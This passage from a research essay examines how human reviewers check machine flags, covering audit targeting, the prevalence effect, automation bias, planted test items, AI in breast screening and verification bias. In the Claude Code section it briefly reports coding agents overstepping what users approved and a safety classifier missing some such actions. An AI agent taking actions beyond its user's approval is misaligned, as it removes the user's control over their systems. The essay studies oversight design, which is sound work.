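An algorithm's choices also depend on what its designers ask it to predict. A tax authority could rank people by how likely they are to have understated their tax, by the amount they are likely to owe or by the amount an audit would recover for each dollar spent. Here is an invented example with two taxpayers:

| | Taxpayer A | Taxpayer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having understated the tax | 60 percent | 30 percent |
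| Amount owed in that case | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected amount owed | $300 | $6,000 |
| Cost of an audit | $20, by mail | $1,000, in person |
| Expected recovery per dollar spent | $15 | $6 |

Given the same data about taxpayers A and B, a ranking by probability puts A first and a ranking by expected amount puts B first. Dividing the expected amount by the cost puts A first again.

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) tested such choices on detailed US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records of about 71,900 tax returns from 2010 to 2014. The IRS had audited these returns as part of a random sample, so the records included results for people it would not normally have suspected. The researchers assumed that the IRS could audit 0.644 percent of taxpayers, its average for those years.

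The researchers first trained models to predict whether someone had understated their tax by more than $200. More flexible models predicted this more accurately than simple ones, but they moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers, even though the random audits showed that understatement becomes more common as income rises. This can happen because an authority that can audit only a tiny share of returns will pick those with the highest predicted probability of understatement, and a group with more understatement overall can still supply few of these.

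When the models instead predicted how much tax was missing, the audits shifted strongly towards people with high incomes and recovered more money. But a model that maximised the return on each dollar spent concentrated audits almost entirely on people with lower incomes, whose audits are often cheap because the IRS does them by mail.

In 2014, the IRS was already auditing the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other income group except people earning nearly $1 million. Standard techniques for making algorithms fairer reduced some of the differences between income groups but cost a lot of revenue. Predicting the amount of missing tax increased revenue and matched audits more closely to where the missing tax was.

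These tests used past returns, and the IRS keeps the details of its real selection models confidential. Earlier research also suggests that random audits miss some evasion by people with high incomes, so even the models that predicted amounts may have selected too few of them. Still, the choice of target clearly affects who gets audited, and people make that choice before the algorithm ranks anyone. Tschiatschek and colleagues would assign that choice to the strategic decision-maker.

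### Private knowledge, good data and separate checkers

Knowledge missing from the data probably helped the inspectors in Senegal with firms for which there were no customs records or other outside information. The restaurant inspectors had less of this advantage. The city moved them to a new area every two years to keep them from getting too close to the businesses they inspected, which also gave them less time to learn about each place. An algorithm could easily include a restaurant's age or whether it serves seafood, if either predicts violations.

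Some knowledge is private only because nobody has recorded it yet. Glaeser and colleagues quote a manager at another inspection department who said restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches, because they get busier. This is a good reason to listen to inspectors, but the department could also add the baseball calendar to its data. A rumour about one owner would be much harder to turn into a general rule.

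Good data can matter more than a sophisticated model. The city's simple average worked because the city had records of past violations for many restaurants. But these records can mislead if a strict inspector wrote up problems that a more lenient one would have ignored. An algorithm trained on them may send inspectors back to the restaurants that the strict inspector used to visit.

Inspectors who both choose and check cases can affect the results even if they open every file. If they looked less carefully at cases they had not chosen, the algorithm's real disadvantage in Senegal was smaller than measured. If inspectors in the restaurant study did the same, the algorithms' real advantage was larger than measured. We cannot tell from either study how much this happened.

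A regulator could reduce the problem by giving all selected cases to other inspectors without revealing who or what chose them. It would also have to count the cases that nobody opened. But an inspector who didn't choose a case won't know what made it look suspicious. If selectors recorded their reasons, the regulator could pass these on for a randomly chosen half of the cases. Any difference in the faults found would show how much knowing the reason helps the inspector.

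## Checking long queues when real faults are rare

Reviewers who check a monitor's flags don't choose which records they read, and most of them are harmless. In the running example, 920 of the 1,000 flagged records are clean. After a long run of clean records, people may judge the next one differently. The best-studied change is the *prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

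### A stricter threshold

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) tested for the effect with dashcam footage in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*. Sixteen licensed drivers watched clips a third of a second long, reported whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road, and were told after each answer whether they were right. They missed 18 percent of the hazards when half the clips contained one, and 40 percent when only 4 percent of the clips did. In a later experiment with 32 other drivers, the miss rate was 37 percent when one clip in ten contained a hazard and 57 percent when one in a hundred did, though each person saw only five hazards in the rarer condition.

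People could miss more because they get worse at telling hazards from ordinary traffic, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of targets that a person reports and F the share of harmless items that they wrongly report, and let z turn a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the person tells targets from harmless items
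- criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], measures how much evidence they demand before they report a target.

When hazards became rare in the first experiment, d′ rose only slightly, from 2.31 to 2.53, while c rose from 0.24 to 0.99. The drivers also raised false alarms on fewer harmless clips, 1.4 percent compared with 8.6 percent.

A stricter threshold can be reasonable because it reduces total errors. Suppose 40 of 1,000 clips (4 percent) contain a hazard. With the lenient threshold, a driver would miss about 7 of them and raise about 83 false alarms. With the strict one, the driver would miss about 16 and raise about 13, making about 29 errors instead of 90. The strict threshold is worse only if one miss does more harm than about eight false alarms, as it does in much oversight work.

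In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They too found a large shift in the threshold and no reliable change in sensitivity. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ detectably from novices. The smallest studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller than the average.

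The shift was also larger in studies that told people after every item whether they were right. When Kosovicheva and colleagues withheld that feedback, the effect nearly disappeared, with drivers missing 27 percent of rare hazards and 24 percent of common ones. Many reviewers rarely find out whether they were right, so laboratory results may overstate how strict they become. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widen the category as clear examples become scarce. For example, a moderator who rarely sees a serious violation might start to count borderline posts as violations.

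The rarity of faults is not in itself a reason to let people choose what to check. The monitor's reviewers read 920 clean records, compared with 990 for people who choose their own 1,000 records and about 999 in a random draw. If the prevalence effect were the only difference, the monitor's reviewers should recognise the largest share of the faults in the records they read.

### Not looking, not recognising and letting it pass

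Reviewers miss some faults because they never look at them. Eye-tracking studies cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attribute more than a third of radiologists' missed cancers to this. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner. In other cases, people look straight at something clearly visible and don't notice it. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) call these "looked but failed to see" errors in *Normal blindness*.

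Both kinds of miss are hard to prevent. Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half the drivers in their later experiment about the prevalence effect and told them to avoid it, but the warning had no significant benefit. In other experiments, researchers showed people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at yet, or made them wait before answering, and neither removed the effect.

Habit is a different problem, because a reviewer who has pressed "approve" 200 times may press it again before thinking. Habit wasn't the main reason drivers missed road hazards, since those who could correct each answer still missed 34 percent of rare hazards and 18 percent of common ones. It may matter more for developers who use AI coding agents, which often ask for permission before running a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated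 approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Even an attentive reviewer sometimes cannot see the fault. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents' work with files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge it (some reports fall into both groups). Listing the files at risk in the request might have helped in those 31 cases, where more careful reading would not have.

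### Blood cells on a labelling platform

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misses without changing how rare the targets were. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, they first reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. When 10 percent of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51 percent of them, and the majority answer of seven students missed slightly more.

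Majority votes help only if each person is right more than half the time. If three people each recognise a fault with probability p, independently of one another, the majority recognises it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.4 that is about 0.35, so three reviewers do worse than one. At the 50 percent recognition rate in the running example, a majority of three does as well as one person but takes three times as much reviewing.

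The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and people got feedback only on those. In every condition, 20 percent of the remaining images showed blasts. The researchers varied whether blasts made up 20 or 50 percent of the known-answer images, and whether people gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability on a slider.

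With balanced feedback, people missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, even though blasts were no more common among the images that mattered. In the 20 percent feedback condition, averaging nine people's probability estimates also led to far fewer misses than pooling nine yes-or-no answers.

Probabilities can also be corrected afterwards, or *recalibrated*. The researchers used the known-answer images to fit two numbers, α and β, in this formula, where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one:

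ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

If α is 1 and β is 1.4, a stated probability of 30 percent becomes 63 percent, so the image counts as a blast. A stated probability of 2 percent becomes only about 8 percent. The adjustment recovers cases that people half suspected without adding many false alarms.

The correction worked only when the researchers applied it to the group's combined answers. These are the approximate results with 20 percent blasts in the feedback:

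| Source of the label | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| One person | 35–40 percent |
| Nine people's yes-or-no answers | 28 percent |
| Nine people's probabilities, corrected person by person | 55 percent |
| The same, with a further correction to the group's average | 9 percent |

False alarms stayed at about 3 percent in the last row. Correcting each person separately backfired, probably because each had answered too few known-answer images for a stable fit. The resulting averages were much too low. About three quarters of the images with a group probability between 29 and 43 percent were blasts.

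A team reviewing flagged records could copy much of this by asking reviewers for a probability instead of a verdict and fitting the correction on records with known answers. But 20 percent is a high rate by the standards of oversight, and in the condition shown in the table, the known-answer images had the same share of blasts as the rest. If a team fits the correction on a set with a much higher share of faults than its real queue, the corrected probabilities will probably be too high.

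### Approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic tested people on a much more repetitive task. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command, or it can leave the decision to an automated classifier in what the company calls auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the two disagreements, and the other two cells follow by subtraction:

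| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent. If either could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone, or about half a percentage point. This assumes people would behave the same way with the classifier running, which automation bias makes doubtful.

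People were also less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked 15 percent of the commands it caught, but only 5 percent of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their decisions had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but it suggests that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

This seemingly strong evidence against human review applies less to people who check a monitor's flags. Fixed rules triggered these prompts whether or not anything looked suspicious, so a prompt gave the tester almost no information about danger. In contrast, a flag in the running example has an 8 percent chance of being right. Reviewers who saw only commands that a classifier had already flagged as suspicious might block far more of them.

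The setting probably made the testers perform worse too. They weren't working on their own code, had little to lose, and had less chance to use the main thing a real user knows, which is what they asked the agent to do. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the classifier allowed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. An attentive user could have corrected that mistake. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably" a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

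The company was also announcing a product change that these results supported. It didn't report how many harmless commands were blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The earlier version blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 actual tool calls by Anthropic employees. I don't think any of these objections explains away a gap of 143 to 937, but they limit what we can conclude from it about other kinds of review.

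Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through fastest from the start. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands probably weren't harder to spot.

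Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which doesn't by itself show that they are making mistakes. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, someone who rejected all of the dangerous commands and no others would approve 99.9 percent. Some users may also be supervising in another way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, reports that those who watch the agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval requests less closely.

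The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People may scrutinise a few large decisions better than many small ones, which would be a good reason to ask them fewer questions. But a developer may also reject a harmless plan just to get a better version. To compare the two kinds of review, Anthropic would need to know how many plans and commands deserved rejection.

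### Planted test items

Airports project fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, which makes targets less rare. After each one, the *threat image projection* system tells the screener that it was a test. The share of fake weapons that a screener catches also serves as a performance score. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

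Planted items can improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, planting one test display for every three real ones raised the share of real targets found from 69 to 74 percent. Most of the gain came without feedback, apparently because people came to expect more targets.

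When people searched for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one kind of target, people improved only at finding that kind. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted items drew their eyes to similar shapes. They overlooked fewer targets, but were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. If an oversight team plants only obvious cases of data theft, reviewers may get better only at spotting obvious data theft.

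More hits can also come with more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two readers per image with one reader whose workload included enough planted targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. With simulated tumours, the single readers found more targets but had more false alarms, and sensitivity (how well readers told targets from non-targets) stayed about the same. The researchers could not recommend a clinical trial.

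Planted items also take up reading time. Suppose the team in the running example replaces 100 of its 1,000 flagged records, chosen at random, with planted faults. The remaining 900 contain about 72 real faults instead of 80, so reviewers have to recognise about 56 percent of them, up from 50 percent, to find the same 40. In return, the team can estimate how often reviewers recognise faults. If reviewers catch 60 of the 100 planted faults, they probably recognise between 50 and 70 percent of faults of that kind.

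That score is reliable only if the planted items are realistic, because screeners who learn to spot the fakes can score well and still miss a real weapon. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88 percent of planted images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the planted images, they judged about a third unrealistic because the threat passed through another object, sat at an odd angle, or was somewhere no attacker would have hidden it. The problem affected 65 percent of the images with threats among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with threats in bags.

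Someone also has to collect the scores. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that airports weren't sending all their scores to the national database, which limited the use of those scores in training.

An oversight team can check whether its planted faults resemble real ones. To do this, it needs a second group to reread some of the records that reviewers passed and estimate how many real faults they missed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio for finding blind spots that a checker shares with the system it checks. The ratio is the checker's miss rate on the system's own flaws divided by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. If reviewers miss 50 percent of real faults and 25 percent of planted ones, the ratio is 2. Either the planted faults are too easy or the real ones fall where the reviewers are weakest, and in both cases the score from planted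 faults overstates how well reviewers catch real ones.

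## How seeing the machine's verdict changes the reviewer's

Reviewers who open a flagged record already know a machine found it suspicious. A flag is useful evidence, but people can give it too much weight. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the errors of automation bias into two kinds. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong flag, such as ordering a biopsy because software marked a harmless spot. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as pilots can do when they rely on cockpit alerts instead of looking for trouble themselves.

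The running example has so far assumed that reviewers never mark a clean record as faulty. If automation bias led them to confirm 5 percent of the 920 false alarms, they would wrongly confirm 46 clean records, more than the 40 faults they correctly confirm. Reviewers can also make errors of omission, even though they open only flagged records. If a monitor highlights one passage in a long transcript, a reviewer who reads only that passage will miss a fault elsewhere in the transcript.

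Even experienced reviewers seem to be misled when a machine's verdict is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists, including experienced ones, were significantly less accurate.

### Overriding too little or too much

People can also reject good advice. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong. In the running example, reviewers pass 40 faulty records that the monitor correctly flagged. They might do this because they distrust a monitor that raises so many false alarms, but the prevalence effect could also explain it.

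The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, can't distinguish good judgement from either failure. Suppose two reviewers each check the 1,000 flagged records and reject 920. The first rejects only the clean records. The second confirms 80 at random, catching about 6 faults and missing about 74. Both have an override rate of 92 percent.

A low rate of disagreement with the machine is also hard to interpret. Claude Code users, for example, approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases, according to an audit that the EDPS cites. An auditor would need to know whether the police or the algorithm was right when they disagreed.

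De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task affects whether automation bias or algorithm aversion is more common. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where someone could in principle find the correct answer, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do. Even a good algorithm often gets those predictions wrong, and its users see it fail.

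### Three tests of human overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large US city, where an algorithm recommends release or detention based on a defendant's estimated risk of misconduct (failing to appear in court or committing a new offence before trial). Judges can override either recommendation.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who detained everyone would have no misconduct. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigns cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others, so the researchers could extrapolate from the defendants who were released. Other ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

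Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. Ninety percent of judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

Those better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had committed a serious violent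 offence while on release. A ban on overrides would reduce misconduct on average, but the court would lose the contribution of its best judges.

The second test examined whether people would correct a system that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

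About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from an AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed its advice as readily as the second group followed the fair AI's.

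Few participants consistently followed either AI. When an AI rated one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The advice still affected who got chosen. Participants without an AI favoured women. That preference disappeared among participants who used the fair AI and became a preference for men among those who used the discriminatory one. People can evidently reject much of a system's advice and still make choices that reflect its bias.

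The child-welfare study is more favourable to human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. It also marked some high-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions.

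Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases marked as mandatory, but 57 percent of those marked in error. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Later visits to the families supported these choices. Of the investigated cases in that range, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

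The workers had not ignored the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that a properly working version would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. But the wrong scores were usually close to the right ones, so the study offers less evidence about how workers would handle a large error. The workers also did not catch every error, and they investigated more than half of the wrongly marked cases, although some of those may have deserved investigation for other reasons.

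### Why the call workers did better

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a working algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether call workers noticed when a broken tool showed a different score from the one it should have calculated. The call workers might still have done worse than a working tool, and the judges might have noticed if their algorithm had been broken.

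The studies also differed in what information people had. Call workers had the details of the call and could open the family's records, which were still correct when the tool had wrongly read a zero. Participants in the hiring and lending experiment saw only six characteristics of each applicant, the same six the discriminatory AI used, so they had no other facts to check its advice against. The judges knew things the algorithm didn't, but most of them used that knowledge badly.

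Training probably mattered too. Allegheny County's workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. An organisation that introduces a monitor may therefore get its best human checking in the first few years, while it still employs people who did the work without one.

The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might instead have persuaded workers that they needn't open the records. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.

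### Early and late verdicts in breast screening

Designers can try to limit automation bias by changing when reviewers see the machine's verdict, since reviewers can't defer to a verdict they haven't seen. In breast screening, software can route scans before anyone reads them, for example by sending the riskier ones to two radiologists instead of one. It can also mark suspicious areas while a radiologist is reading, or show an alert only after a radiologist has judged a scan normal.

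Two large studies combined these designs in different ways:

| When the AI's result appears | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | A visible risk score, which also sets the number of readers | A "normal" tag on more than half of the scans |
| During reading | Marks on higher-risk scans, after a first look without them | Nothing further |
| After a "normal" judgement | Nothing further | An alert if the AI finds the scan highly suspicious |

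Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe MASAI, a randomised trial, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. Radiologists were also told to call back the riskiest 1 percent of women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The second could see the first one's assessment, so this group wasn't free of outside verdicts either.

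Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026. The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

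| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

The 12 percent fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. But the researchers aimed to rule out a rise of more than 20 percent, and they did. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group also needed 44 percent fewer readings.

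Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. The trial used one AI system in one country, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

PRAIM, reported by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, was larger but not randomised. In it, 119 radiologists read scans from 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each scan, which counted towards the AI group if at least one of them used the AI. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, and called back about the same share of women in both groups.

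The late alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is at least 9 cancers per 100 alerts, close to the monitor's 8 percent precision in the running example. It may be encouraging that radiologists changed their minds about nearly half of the flagged scans, even though most of the accepted alerts were false alarms. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right, but the researchers plan to find out from later diagnoses.

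The "normal" tags could cause errors of omission. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged scans were presumably easier, so the shorter time doesn't prove carelessness. Radiologists in the AI group still found 20 cancers among them. The researchers accept that the tags may "exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms.

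Radiologists in PRAIM also chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI. Some used it to read the scans tagged "normal" and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Before the researchers adjusted for this, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Their adjustment held up in several checks, but PRAIM remains weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

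Both studies support using AI in breast screening, but neither can show when radiologists should see the AI's verdict. Each compared a whole package of AI support with no AI, and neither tested the same AI while varying only whether radiologists saw its verdict before or after reaching their own. Comparing the gains in Sweden with those in Germany wouldn't settle the question, because the software and the number of readers also differed.

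*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter separation in an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. This keeps the AI's result from influencing either initial reading, but the people in the discussion must still decide how to judge a scan that only the AI flagged.

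### Recording a judgement first

Other oversight teams can copy the late alert by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's, as DOCUEVAL does. The EDPS suggests this for work that isn't time-sensitive. Recording the first verdict also makes automation bias easier to detect. If a team knows the right answers for some cases, it can count how often reviewers switched from a right verdict to a wrong one after seeing the machine's, and how often they switched from wrong to right.

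The rule is harder to apply when a review queue contains only flagged records, because reviewers already know that the machine flagged each one. A team could hide the monitor's score, its reasons and any highlighted passage until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. It could also mix in unflagged records, but like planted faults, these would leave reviewers less time for the flagged ones.

Hiding the highlighted passage also slows the review. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per record with the passage and three without it. In the time the team used to spend reading 1,000 flagged records, it can now read 667, which contain about 53 faults if the team picks the records at random. Reviewers would have to recognise 75 percent of those faults, up from 50 percent, to find the same 40.

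PRAIM limited the extra reading time by prompting a second look only when the AI strongly disagreed with a "normal" verdict, which happened in fewer than 1 percent of the AI group's examinations. The median reading time for highly suspicious scans was 99 seconds, but those scans were probably harder to read anyway, so that figure doesn't show how much time the second look added.

Reviewers may read less closely before recording their first verdict if they expect an alert to catch their mistakes. A team could check this by comparing those first verdicts with the verdicts of reviewers who never see the machine's.

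### Article 14 and nominal review

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider must supply its system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, monitor how it runs, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

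Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some uses in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

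Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not reduce it much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that Article 14's awareness duty is hard to enforce and that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The hiring and lending experiment gives this doubt some support, because participants who were warned that their AI could lead them to discriminate followed it as readily as others followed a fair AI. But the warning was about discrimination, not overreliance, so the experiment didn't directly test what Article 14 requires.

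In 2025, the EDPS raised broader objections to nominal human review, without offering a legal interpretation. Like Poland's employment advisers, people who check a system's output may lack the time, guidance or authority to disagree, and the promise of human review can become an excuse for deploying a defective system. One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for volume, and many processed notices without proper review.

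The EDPS wants organisations to presume that decisions are automated where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Organisations would then have to add effective oversight instead of counting those people's approval as a safeguard.

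## What cannot be learned from the checked cases alone

A team that checks only flagged records never sees the faults the monitor missed. In the running example, if reviewers recognise every fault they read, their log lists the 80 flagged faults but not the other 20, so the monitor's recall appears to be 100 percent when it is 80 percent. If the monitor had caught only 8 faults, the log would list those 8, and recall would still appear to be 100 percent.

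The same log makes the monitor appear to flag every clean record, when it actually flags less than 1 percent of them. Nobody opened any of the 98,980 clean records without a flag, so the only clean records in the log are false alarms.

### Verification bias and how to correct it

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, an error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when the test's result influences which patients get a definitive diagnosis. Mammography is a typical case, as Broemeling (2011) explains in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*. Women with suspicious mammograms usually get a biopsy, while women with normal ones usually don't.

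In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction that researchers still use. It needs definitive results for at least some of the people who tested negative. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
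| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who have a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers that the biopsies find | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91 percent (doctors call this sensitivity). The correction takes three steps:

1. Biopsies found cancer in two thirds of the patients with abnormal scans. Applied to all 100 such patients, that rate gives about 67 cancers.
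2. Biopsies found cancer in 12.5 percent of the patients with normal scans. Applied to all 400, that gives 50 cancers.
3. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of 57 percent.

The share of healthy patients whom the scan correctly clears rises instead, from 58 to 91 percent. Corrections can be just as large with real patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) discusses a heart scan for which the correction lowered recall from 98 to 65 percent and raised the share of healthy patients correctly cleared from 13 to 67 percent.

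For a monitor, let F be the number of flagged records. Reviewers check f of them and find a faults. Let U be the number of unflagged records, of which they check u and find b faults. Then:

estimated recall = (F × a/f) / (F × a/f + U × b/u)

If nobody checks any unflagged records, b/u is 0/0 and the formula has no answer.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who were verified are as likely to be ill as those who were not. In the example, doctors might have ordered the 40 biopsies after normal scans because those patients had worrying symptoms. If only 2 percent of the other 360 patients had cancer, the scan's true recall would be about 85 percent, and the correction would have replaced an overestimate with a much larger underestimate.

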